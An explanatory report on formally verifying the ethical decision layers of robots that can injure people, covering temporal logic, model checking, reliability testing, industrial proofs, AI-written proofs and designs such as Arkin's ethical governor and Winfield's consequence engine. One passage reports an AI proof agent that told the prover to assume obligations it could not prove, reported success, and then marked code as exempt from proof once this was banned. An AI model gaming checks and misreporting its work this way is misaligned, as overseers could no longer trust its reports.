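# Formal verification of the ethical decision layer in robots that can cause physical harm

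## What it means to prove something about a robot

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system, or a model of it, meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Computer scientists first developed the technique for software and electronic hardware. Since the mid-2010s, a small research community has also applied it to a robot's ethical layer (or "moral core"), the part of the software that ranks, blocks or proposes actions on ethical grounds. For example, a robot might have orders to stay where it is while somebody nearby walks towards an open hatch. Its ethical layer might contain a rule that letting a person come to harm is worse than disobeying an order, and a proof can show that the software applies this rule in every situation the model covers. The proof does not show whether the ranking is a good one or whether the robot's cameras detected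 the person.

This report concerns robots that can injure or kill people, including self-driving cars, drones, industrial arms, care robots that carry people or fetch things for them, humanoids, and machines that carry weapons. All of them have actuators, which are parts that turn a command into physical movement or force, such as a motor, a brake or a gripper. Software without actuators can physically injure someone only if a person or another machine acts on its output, but a robot carries out commands directly, so a bad command may do damage before anyone can react. Engineers call a system safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or cause serious damage.

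The injury statistics so far come mostly from workplaces. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) counted 41 deaths. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), an analysis of US severe-injury reports, identified 77 robot accidents between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of them, mainly amputating fingers or fracturing heads and torsos, and mobile robots caused 23, mainly breaking legs and feet. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* examined 369 accidents to robot operators in Korea from 2009 to 2019, all but 14 of them in manufacturing.

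These figures are probably a poor guide to the future. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017) points out that earlier autonomous machines either worked in a segregated space or had no means of damaging their surroundings, whereas driverless vehicles work outside segregated spaces and can cause damage. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) includes Waymo's cars, Starship's delivery robots, Skydio's camera drones and Tesla's Optimus humanoid among the robots now in use. In September 2026 Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid designed to work safely close to people, which Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes as a milestone for the industry. The people at risk therefore include passengers, pedestrians and household visitors as well as factory staff.

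### From sensor to motor

Most robot software does four jobs. It turns raw sensor readings into observations, for instance that there is an obstacle two metres ahead. It combines observations over time into a world model, the robot's internal representation of its surroundings, and uses this to predict the effects of its actions. It selects a high-level action, such as going to the loading bay, waiting or turning back. Then it converts that action into a path and motor signals, and keeps correcting the signals as the robot drifts off course.

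Gammelli and colleagues call this cycle See-Think-Act and say that it rarely runs as a single loop. In their example of a quadrotor drone, object detection handles about 30 camera frames a second, the 3D map updates about twice a second, the planner runs about ten times a second, and the flight controller runs around 200 times a second. The planner may therefore be using a map that is half a second old, and a drone flying at ten metres a second travels five metres in that time.

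The important boundary for verification is between high-level decisions and motor control. High-level decisions are discrete, with the robot picking one option from a list. Motor control involves speeds, angles and forces that vary smoothly, which engineers describe with differential equations. A system that combines the two is called a hybrid system. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) puts decision-making in a separate component. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues recommend the same separation in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) because engineers can then use a different verification technique for each part.

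Some recent robot designs use one learned model that maps camera images directly to actions, and may have no separate decision component to examine. Research on verified ethical layers mostly assumes that such a component exists.

### Writing the claim down

The rule "keep away from people" is too vague to prove. It doesn't specify how far away the robot must stay, for how long, or whether the rule still applies when the robot is handing somebody a cup. Researchers usually make such rules precise with temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 181 papers and found that 90 stated their properties in temporal logic and another 21 used a probabilistic version of it.

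The building blocks are simple statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "a person is in the zone". Linear temporal logic treats the robot's behaviour as an endless sequence of moments and adds operators:

- G p ("always"): p is true now and at every later step.
- F p ("eventually"): p is true now or at some later step.
- X p ("next"): p is true at the next step.
- p U q ("until"): q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.

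The operators can be nested. GF p means that p will be true again and again, for ever. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes a mobile robot that must keep returning to the kitchen (GF kitchen), go to the meeting room straight after each visit (G(kitchen → X room)), and avoid an epoxy floor. The paper writes the last requirement as ¬G epoxy, where ¬ means "not", but "never on the epoxy" should be G ¬epoxy. As printed, the formula requires only that the robot be off the epoxy at some moment, so a robot that left the floor once and then drove back onto it for good would comply.

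The slip is harmless in a tutorial, but a verification tool would check the formula as written, and a robot with epoxy on its wheels could pass. Validation guards against this by checking that the specification describes what people need, whereas verification checks that the system meets the specification. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's old wording, in which the question for verification is "Am I building the product right?" and the question for validation is "Am I building the right product?"

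### Two forms of proof

In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) set out the two basic forms a formal claim can take. By convention, φ stands for the property to be proved.

The first claim is M ⊨ φ, which means that the model M satisfies the property φ. M is a simplified description of the system as a set of states and the possible moves between them. A model checker checks the claim by automatically exploring every state the model can reach to see whether the property always holds. If the property fails, the model checker returns a counterexample, which is a path from the starting state to the violation.

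The other form is ⊢ ψ → φ, which means that the property φ follows from ψ, a description of the system in logical formulas. Theorem proving establishes this by deriving φ from axioms in logical steps that a computer checks. Luckcuck considers it harder to learn and to explain to outsiders than model checking, but it can handle systems with infinitely many states.

Model checking is much more common than theorem proving. Of the papers Azaiez and colleagues reviewed, 130 used model checking and 18 used theorem proving, although theorem proving has become more common in recent years. A current example is *LEAP* (2026), in which a language model helps write the formal specification of a robot's task, and a verifier built on the proof checker Lean must approve each motion plan before it runs. Some plans can be approved without a proof, because one of the system's settings also accepts plans that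 score above a threshold on an estimate.

### A cart with four states

The following example is small enough to check by hand. A cart works in a marked zone of a warehouse, and the property is that whenever a person is in the zone, the drive is off in the next step:

φ = G(person → X ¬drive)

Real robot cells have lacked this protection. According to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, a 63-year-old worker adjusted a sensor in a robot cell in March 2018, had the operator restart the equipment, and watched two complete cycles without incident. During the third cycle, the worker stepped into one robot's area, and the robot came down and killed them.

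The model of the cart has four states, determined by whether a person is in the zone and whether the drive is on. People can enter or leave at any time, so the zone may be empty or occupied after any state. The software controls only the drive. In the first design, a running drive stays on while the zone is empty and switches off if a person is there. A drive that is off switches on again after one step so that the cart can resume work.

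| State | Person in zone | Drive | Next states, first design | Next states, repaired design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | no | off | B or C | B or C |
| B | no | on | B or C | B or C |
| C | yes | on | A or D | A or D |
| D | yes | off | B or C | A or D |

A model checker begins at A and follows every arrow. From A it reaches B and C, and B leads to no new states. C has a person in the zone, so the drive must be off in the next step, and it is off in both possible next states, A and D. D also has a person in the zone, but both of its possible next states, B and C, have the drive on. The property therefore fails, and the counterexample is the path A, C, D, C. The cart starts up just as somebody steps in, stops as it should, and one step later drives off again with the person still there. A tester who stepped in front of the cart and walked away once it stopped might never discover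 the fault.

The repaired design switches the drive on only if the zone is empty now. This changes only D's row in the table. The check has to start again from A because a repair can open up new paths. All four states are still reachable. A person is present only in C and D, and these states lead only to A or D, where the drive is off. So M ⊨ φ for the repaired design.

Theorem proving reaches the same result without listing the states. Let ψ be the repaired rule that the drive is on in the next step exactly when the zone is empty now, written G(X drive ↔ ¬person). Consider any moment at which a person is in the zone. By ψ, the drive is off in the next step. Since the moment was arbitrary, this always holds, which is φ. The same proof would work if the cart also had a battery level, a load and a thousand possible positions, as long as the rule stayed the same. A model checker may have to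 work through the combinations. Each additional yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, a problem known as state explosion, so that 20 facts give about a million states and 40 give about a trillion.

It is worth looking at what φ permits. On the move from A to C the drive comes on at the very moment somebody enters, and for one step the cart is under power with a person in the zone. One might therefore want the stronger property that the drive is never on while a person is there, G ¬(person ∧ drive). But people in this model can enter at any step, so the only cart that satisfies it is one that never switches its drive on. Fisher and colleagues describe the same trap in air traffic control, where a system could keep the airspace free of conflicts by grounding all aircraft. An "always" property therefore usually needs an "eventually" property beside it. For the cart, G(¬person → F drive)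 will do: whenever the zone is empty, the drive eventually comes on. The repaired cart satisfies this and a permanently idle one does not. (Neither formula settles how far a cart rolls once its drive is off, which is a question about continuous motion.)

Published examples can be nearly as small. *Environment Modeling During Model Checking of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) tests a deliberately faulty car that crosses a junction whenever its light is green. The property being checked is that the car and a pedestrian are never crossing at the same time. The checker returned two counterexamples. In the more obvious one, the pedestrian walks out on red. In the other, both obey the lights, but the pedestrian sets off on green and is only halfway across when the lights change and the car starts.

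### Implicit and explicit ethical machines

The repaired cart protects people, but nothing in its software represents harm or compares one harm with another. Moor (2006), in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, would call it an implicit ethical agent, a machine with ethical considerations built in by its designers, like a cash machine with a daily withdrawal limit. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical principles and reasons with them to make decisions. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor describes such machines as "acting from ethics, not merely according to ethics". Robots with an ethical layer, rather than a fixed safety rule, are explicit ethical agents, and they are the subject from here on. They are still research machines, and Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, knew of none in real-world use.

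*On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency* (Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2018) uses a different criterion from Moor's. It counts a machine as explicitly ethical only if nobody can guarantee that it will always choose an ethical action. Proving that guarantee would then turn an explicit machine into an implicit one, and the paper does count as implicit an unmanned vehicle under Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", which constrains the vehicle's choices with ethical rules. Moor's criterion seems better here because it depends on what the software represents, not on how well outsiders can predict it. It also fits Dennis and Fisher's reason for verifying such machines, which is that an explicitly ethical robot is not a full moral agent that could answer for its own reasoning, so the people who build or deploy it have to make sure that the reasoning is sound.

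## Why safety-critical engineers use proof as well as testing

Engineers test a robot's software extensively by running it and counting the failures. This finds many faults, but it can't show in any realistic amount of time that deadly failures are as rare as people want.

### How long a test would have to run

To be 95% confident that a robot's software fails dangerously less than λ times an hour on average, a tester needs to run it for about 3/λ hours without a dangerous failure. This assumes a constant average failure rate, so software that fails at rate λ has a probability of e^(−λT) of running for T hours without failing. That probability falls to 5% when T is ln(20)/λ, or roughly 3/λ. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same rule, with 4.6 in place of 3 for 99% confidence.

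| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed (95% confidence) | Time for one robot | Time for 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The bottom row, one failure in a billion hours, is a civil aviation requirement. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, call it probably the most frequently quoted requirement of its kind, although it excludes software faults. Household robots may not need to be that reliable, but to demonstrate even the reliability in the middle row, a manufacturer would have to run 1,000 robots day and night for more than three years without a dangerous failure. If the software changed, the test would have to start again.

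Butler and Finelli made the classic version of this argument at NASA's Langley Research Center, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, and asked how long one should expect to wait for even the first failure. With one unit, the expected wait is 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years. With ten thousand units running at once, it is still 114 years.

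Programs become more reliable as programmers fix them, but extrapolating from that trend does not make testing alone practical. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure on any given input was 0.98 after the first fix and below 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend held, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing.

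Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and combine the outputs by vote. Three mediocre programs could make one excellent system this way only if they rarely made the same mistake at once, and programmers tend to go wrong in the same places. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing would not reliably reveal these joint failures. If they occurred once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would most likely show none.

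The argument is weaker for software that rarely receives inputs, as might be true of some ethical layers. Butler and Finelli assume software that receives ten inputs a second, as a flight controller does. If it received one input a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, their million years would shrink to about 16 months. An ethical layer that acts only when somebody is in danger may receive inputs even less often. By Ladkin and Littlewood's figures, 30,000 demands without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that software that works on demand fails on fewer than one in 10,000, and a simulator could run that many in an afternoon.

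But the statistics hold only if the test inputs have the same distribution as the inputs in later use, and Ladkin and Littlewood insist that it must be exactly the same. They describe a developer who assured assessors that some software did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended. Nobody knows the distribution of emergencies that a care robot will meet over ten years in other people's homes. Somebody would also have to decide, 30,000 times, whether the robot's answer was right. And an ethical layer that checks every action the robot proposes is one of the fast systems anyway.

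### What a proof does differently

Butler and Finelli write that software, which doesn't wear out like a brake pad, is "either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification", and its failures look random only because the inputs that trigger them arrive at random times. Engineers can therefore try to prove that no such input exists instead of estimating how often one arrives. The theorem-proving argument about the warehouse cart did this in a few lines. It covered every moment when a person is in the zone, without anyone having to observe a billion entries.

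*When Formal Systems Kill* (Abramson and Pike, 2011) explains why software needs proof more than bridges or aircraft wings do. Engineers can build a wing to carry one and a half times the load they expect, and a small change to its shape has a small effect on how it flies. Software has no equivalent safety factor, because changing a single 1 to a 0 can reverse what a program does.

Robot software can benefit in the same way. Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides (2013), in *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software*, analysed an experimental robot for surgery at the base of the skull. The surgeon and the robot arm hold the tool together, and the software must stop the tool from crossing a boundary the surgeon set before the operation. A test can try only one pattern of pushing at a time, but Kouskoulas et al. proved for a simplified version of the control algorithm that a tool which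 starts on the safe side stays there however the surgeon pushes it.

Engineers still need to test a system they have proved correct. Abramson and Pike open with the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning about some code: "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." A proof covers only the property somebody wrote down, and it holds only under assumptions about the hardware and the surroundings. For example, fault-tolerant computers in airliners can mask a certain number of faults, but a proof that they do so does not cover a flight with more faults than that. Because the number of faults stays within that limit only with some probability, the verified system is only probably correct.

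Butler and Finelli's arithmetic is also a problem for advocates of proof, because it applies to methods as well as to programs. Showing by experiment that verified software fails less than once in a billion hours would require running it for billions of hours. They conclude that, at such low failure rates, engineers have to choose between formal verification and rival methods by extrapolation or by reasoning without experiments. Industrial experience can show that proof catches faults that testing missed, but it can't confirm that the failure rate is that low.

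### What industry has proved

The best-known industrial success is the driverless line 14 of the Paris metro. Matra Transport International used the B method to write the line's safety-critical software, both on the trains and at the trackside. In B, engineers start with an abstract model of what the software must do, refine it step by step towards program code, and prove that each new version still satisfies the one before. The models for line 14 ran to more than 110,000 lines and became 86,000 lines of Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical work. The project's promoters say that no bugs were found after the proof was complete, in validation, integration, on-site testing or service. That record is impressive, although the promoters have an interest in reporting it, and the line also uses a specially coded processor to guard against hardware errors, which no proof about the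 program would catch.

*Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, shows where the effort went on later rail projects. On the Canarsie line project in New York, which finished in about 2006, turning the requirements into formal statements took 28 person-months. Refining them into code, completing the proofs that needed human help, and functional testing took nine person-months each. So about half the work was deciding exactly what to prove, and the team still spent as long on testing as on proving. On another project, software proved nearly 97% of 43,610 proof obligations (the separate small claims that a proof tool has to establish), and people dealt with the remaining 1,400 or so in 4.6 person-months.

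Rail software of this kind suits proof because it has a fixed job on a fixed track. An operating-system kernel, the innermost program on a computer, is a harder case. It controls what every other program may access, so a fault in it can undermine everything else. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a proof that the roughly 8,700 lines of C code in a small kernel called seL4 do only what its specification allows. Klein and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took 20.5. Nine of those 20.5 person-years went into general tools and libraries, and they expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take six. The whole project cost $362 per line of code, compared with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a conventional high-security certificate, which provides weaker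 assurance.

Student projects and other early use had uncovered 16 defects in the kernel's C code before its verification began in earnest. Verification uncovered another 144, many of them typing errors or misreadings of the specification. But the verified kernel was slower to change. Adding interrupts and a fuller memory system took several months of design and coding, then one and a half to two person-years of re-verification. The verified code for passing messages between programs also ran more slowly, taking 227 processor cycles per message against 188 for the team's fastest unverified version.

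A further 4.1 person-years went into security proofs, which show among other things that the kernel enforces limits on which programs may change or read which data. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) mentions that these proofs were used on an autonomous helicopter in HACMS, a US military research programme, to show that untrusted components cannot interfere with critical ones. This does not prove that the helicopter avoids collisions, but a robot with a separate ethical layer needs this kind of isolation, because otherwise a faulty camera driver could overwrite the layer's rules.

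### Proofs written by AI

Verified software remained rare because people had to write the proofs by hand, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026). The paper's method is to have Claude Code, an AI coding agent with no special training in proof, write the entire proof of a lemma (an intermediate result). Approaches like this have greatly changed the economics of verification in the past year.

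The clearest example is Kaashoek and Zeldovich's own project, in which the two MIT researchers used Claude Code to verify xv6, a teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of code. The proof runs to about 1.6 million lines, of which agents wrote nearly 1.3 million and other tools generated the rest. The project took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in AI subscriptions, plus some rented computers. It exposed 11 bugs in the kernel, several of which could crash it, and a bug in the official model of the processor.

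The top-level theorem guarantees that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a listed set of errors in reply. This holds however the eight processor cores interleave their work, and it accounts for power cuts at any moment. Like the warehouse cart that never starts its drive, a kernel that printed nothing would comply. Kaashoek and Zeldovich dealt with this by running the system and checking that it printed something, so a one-minute test covered a gap left by a proof of more than a million lines.

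The xv6 proof took two people 102 days, or at most about 200 person-days, whereas the seL4 proof took 20.5 person-years. The two projects differ in ways that make this comparison imperfect. The seL4 proof also establishes that every call to the kernel finishes, which the xv6 proof doesn't, and the xv6 project built on a logic and a processor model that other researchers had spent years developing. But the xv6 proof covers several cores running at once, and hardware details that the seL4 team assumed to be correct. Even allowing generously for these differences, the xv6 proof took far less human time.

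Reducing maintenance work may matter more for robots, because they receive software updates. A proof about last month's version is of little use if redoing it for the new version takes too much work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof 26 times for new versions of xv6. The typical update took 35 minutes of the agent's time and two prompts, and the slowest took about 12 hours.

Other projects point the same way, though their figures measure different things:

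- Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, reports on 77,700 lines of security software, nearly all of it written by AI agents, in which a prover established 49,280 proof obligations. For one encryption component, about six hours of supervision replaced some six weeks of a junior developer's work. Philipp puts the saving at 20 to 40 times, and describes this single comparison as illustrative only.
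- *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) had agents turn a proof written by a human expert into 1,938 lines that the proof checker Isabelle accepts, for $139 in model fees. That is about seven cents a line.
- *RAIN* (2026) proved over 90% of its targets in a software repository that came out after the language model did, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.
- *SpecAgent* (2026) generates the specifications as well, at an average of 62 cents in model fees. It contrasts this with a manual project on one security-certificate parser that took five months, but the 62 cents is an average and shouldn't be read as the price of redoing that parser.

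*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that AI has changed how much effort it takes to produce a proof but not, by itself, how much it takes to trust one. A proof checker checks the logical steps, so nobody has to read all 1.6 million lines about xv6. Somebody still has to read the definitions that give the final theorem its meaning, which for xv6 come to 4,627 lines, plus about 21,000 lines describing the processor.

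A proof can pass a machine check and still fail to establish what it claims. When Philipp's agent couldn't prove some obligations, it inserted commands telling the prover to assume them, then reported success. A human reviewer noticed. After Philipp banned these commands, the agent began marking pieces of code as exempt from proof. People can also undermine a proof by accident. Abramson and Pike recall a published theory of communication protocols, with machine-checked proofs, in which three of the four basic assumptions turned out to be inconsistent. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so the checker accepted the proofs. Neither the reviewers nor the researchers who cited the work in two or three dozen papers noticed the problem, and it was found only because the full formal version was public.

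Most of Philipp's proofs show that a program will not overflow a number or read outside its memory. They don't show that it computes the right answer, and some faults remained despite them. Preventing crashes helps a robot's ethical layer, but it would be more useful to have a proof that the layer never prefers a worse action to a better one. AI can't make that proof easier to produce until somebody has defined "worse".

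### Why the standards still lean on testing and process

Despite this record, regulators mostly don't insist on proof, though the main software standards all provide for it.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. At the highest, SIL 4, a function that runs continuously should fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. The standard recommends formal methods at the middle levels and highly recommends them at SIL 4. The European rail standard EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced in 2023, highly recommended them at its two highest levels, and rail manufacturers have taken the advice most seriously. ClearSy's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* lists 62,056 proofs for 186,440 lines of safety code in an automatic shuttle at Roissy, near Paris. In aviation, DO-178C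 sets objectives for software development, and its supplement DO-333 lets developers meet many of them with formal analysis instead of reviews or tests, though they still have to run tests on the real hardware.

A developer can usually replace a "highly recommended" technique with another and justify the choice. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that IEC 61508 sets a reliability target for a safety function but doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets its share of that target. The standard recommends development methods instead. Ladkin and Littlewood think the demonstration should be routine, but they know of very few cases in which anyone has done it adequately. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4, yet recognises elsewhere that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate reliability that high.

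Most certificates are therefore based on how the software was developed. An assessor can check that a team wrote down its requirements, reviewed the code, traced each requirement to a test and ran the tests. This is sensible, since careless teams write worse software. But it takes judgement to conclude from these checks that the software fails less than once in 100 million hours. No one has measured the link between process and failure rate, for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave.

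Proof could narrow that gap, but there are good reasons why it hasn't done so more often. Abramson and Pike name three obstacles: requirements are hard to state precisely, proofs about programs are computationally hard, and the systems are enormous. They cite an estimate of a billion lines of code on the Airbus A380, though much of that isn't safety-critical. Before AI agents, proving properties of a program could also take nine times as much work as writing it, as it did for seL4. Habit also plays a part. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop with 30 participants, concludes that academics already have techniques for some of the field's problems, but that these techniques haven't had the "cut-through" to become regular practice. It describes the assurance of autonomous systems as a whole as unresolved.

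### When does proof become a duty?

Abramson and Pike think that ethicists have neglected the question of when an engineer is morally obliged to use a mathematical method that can rule out some deadly software faults. Engineers can prove things about a computer, under stated assumptions, because it follows formal rules. The question hardly arises for a bridge, because nobody can prove a theorem about steel and concrete in the same sense.

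They don't claim that such an obligation always exists. By their account, most specialists regard verification as best practice for safety-critical and security-critical systems, but as a moral imperative only in a few circumstances. They also describe what they call the formal methods dilemma. If proof is best practice, an engineer who doesn't use it is negligent or incompetent. But proof is beyond the ability of typical software engineers, or takes too much of their time, so it can't be best practice.

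The second half of that dilemma described 2011 and is now outdated. Philipp supervised the agents without writing any code, contracts or proof steps, and six hours is a reasonable time to spend on a component that could hurt somebody. The point about ability is less outdated. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are leading experts on operating systems, and they typed about 160,000 words of instructions to their agents, including decisions about which abstractions to use. An ordinary robotics team without that expertise might correctly prove an unimportant property.

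A manufacturer with a limited safety budget could also object that better brakes or another proximity sensor would prevent more injuries than a proof, and this is probably often true. When a proof took 20 person-years, this was a strong argument against verifying almost anything. It is much weaker when the component is small, its failure could kill, and its designers can already state what it must never do. Once proving such a component safe takes only days or weeks of work, a company that skips the proof should have to justify that decision.

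For more than twenty years, Abramson and Pike write, specialists predicted that lawsuits would force companies to use formal methods. They expected that after somebody suffered a loss, a court would find that best practice included these methods and hold firms without them liable. No such suits had appeared by 2011. A flaw in Intel's Pentium processor, however, cost the company about half a billion dollars in the 1990s, which led Intel and other chipmakers to add formal-methods experts to their testing staff. Flawed chips have to be replaced, whereas software can be patched. Robots fall somewhere in between, since a patch can correct a robot's later decisions but can't undo an injury.

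An ethical layer is in some respects a good candidate for formal proof. It makes discrete choices, it can be far smaller than the robot's vision or motion software, and it is meant to follow stated principles. These advantages depend on the designers having kept the layer separate from the rest of the robot.

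## Placing ethical decisions in a separate layer

Moving a robot's ethical choices into a small, separate component makes it easier to prove things about them. A robot's camera can produce too many different images to list, but a component that reads ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether a person is in danger or whether the robot has orders to stay put, can receive only 1,024 different inputs, and a model checker can try them all. Designers who want such a proof also have good reason to ensure that every command passes through this component before reaching an actuator.

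Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, add an ethical layer to the three levels that most robot controllers have. The top level sets goals ("deliver the package to room 221"), the middle one breaks them into tasks ("open the door"), and the lowest turns tasks into movements of particular joints. The ethical layer checks proposals from all three before the robot acts. Vanderelst and Winfield concede that human ethical decisions most likely use the same mechanisms as other decisions, but they keep the layer separate for practical reasons. A last check before execution can catch a mistake made at any of the three levels, and engineers can examine and verify the layer separately from the rest of the robot.

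Separation also has drawbacks. The layer has only the facts that the other software supplies, so if the vision system misses a person, the layer can apply its rules correctly and still allow the robot to hurt that person. The proof also doesn't cover commands that reach the motors by another route.

### A veto on lethal force

The oldest of these designs is the ethical governor, which Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, built as a prototype for a simulated armed drone. The name comes from the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine within set limits. The drone's controller proposes an attack, and the governor lets the command through, modifies it or blocks it, in three steps:

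1. It turns sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is close to a cultural landmark".
2. It compares these statements with a list of prohibitions, from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and a list of obligations, from the rules of engagement alone. An attack passes only if it breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation calls for it.
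3. It searches for the way of attacking that would do the least collateral damage, and blocks the attack if even that damage is out of proportion to the target's military importance.

In one simulation, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The controller proposed an attack, as the researchers had set it to do for any identified enemy, but the governor blocked it because a cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found and allowed an attack that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. That decision depended on a table of acceptable damage, whose values the researchers had made up for the demonstration.

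The weak point is the first step. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, note that the work assumes the drone can tell legitimate targets from other people, and that the test scenarios supplied this information in advance. (Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman that he didn't know whether the US Defense Department intended to use the design.)

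### When doing nothing causes the harm

A governor that can only veto replaces a bad action with no action. This suits weapons fairly well, since wrongly holding fire is usually safer than wrongly firing, but it doesn't suit a robot that could save somebody by moving.

Suppose a robot is driving to a loading bay while a person nearby walks towards an open hatch. The robot proposes to drive on, which hurts nobody directly, so an ethical layer that checks only a list of prohibited actions allows it. If the designers also prohibit letting people come to harm, the layer vetoes driving on and the robot stops, but the person still falls through the hatch. To prevent the fall, the layer needs a list of alternative actions that includes a rescue, and it must be able to reject standing still.

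Dennis and Fisher call this ability proactivity, and found that most of the systems they surveyed lacked it. One exception was a later version of Arkin's governor, which monitors conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. It stays inactive until it detects something like a raised voice, then uses its rules to select a remark or gesture, rather than vetoing a robot's plans. Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, describe a test in which the robot warned that a patient had previously reacted badly to a medicine.

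A separate ethical layer can intervene too much. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a home-support robot whose owner smokes. They suggest that the robot might check that the owner understands the risks and then leave them alone.

### The consequence engine

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) treat inaction as one more action to evaluate. Their robot contains a simulator, which they call a consequence engine. Every half second, the engine uses the current positions and headings of the robot and everyone near it to simulate what would happen to each of them under every action available to the robot. An evaluator scores the danger to each individual, and a short piece of logic uses the scores to decide which actions the robot's controller may choose from.

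In the worked example, a person is walking towards a hole and the robot has four options. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into person |
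| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Person falls in |

Under the rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the person. Here that action is "ahead right", so the robot deliberately collides with the person to keep them out of the hole.

An article on Robohub stresses that the engine only rules out actions. But when the list of options is complete, ruling out all but one has the same effect as choosing the one that remains. Here the engine rejects three of the four actions, including standing still, which leaves the robot with one.

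As printed, though, the rule can allow the robot to go into the hole when this helps nobody. Suppose the person is in no danger from the hole but would be hit if the robot turned right. The person's scores are then 0, 0, 4 and 0. Because they aren't all equal, the second half of the rule applies and allows every action that scores 0 for the person, including "straight ahead", which takes the robot into the hole. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) fix this in the version they wrote for verification, which keeps the actions that are best for people and then, from those, the ones that are best for the robot.

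The physical robots used a weighted sum instead of either form of the rule. They added up weighted scores for the robot's progress and for the danger to each party, and took the action with the best total. A sum can reproduce a strict ranking if the weights are right, but it can also go wrong without anyone noticing. Adding the two columns of the table gives 8 for the collision and 10 for standing still, so the robot still saves the person. If a collision were rescored as 6 instead of 4, the totals would be 12 and 10, and the robot would stand still. Under the strict ranking, the robot would still choose the collision, because 6 is less than 10.

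### One robot in danger, then two

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. Robot A had the consequence engine, and robot H stood in for a human. H drove straight ahead and steered around obstacles, but it couldn't detect the hole. A could save H by driving into its path, because H would then swerve to avoid A.

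The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time. In each half second it could simulate 300 seconds of events, enough to look ten seconds ahead for each of 30 possible actions.

On its own, A always drove around the hole. When H was heading for the hole, A in every run left its route, diverted H and went on to its goal. The researchers then added a second stand-in, H2, the same distance from the hole as H. In 33 runs, A saved at least one of them about 58% of the time (about 19 runs), including both 9% of the time (three runs). It saved neither in the remaining 14.

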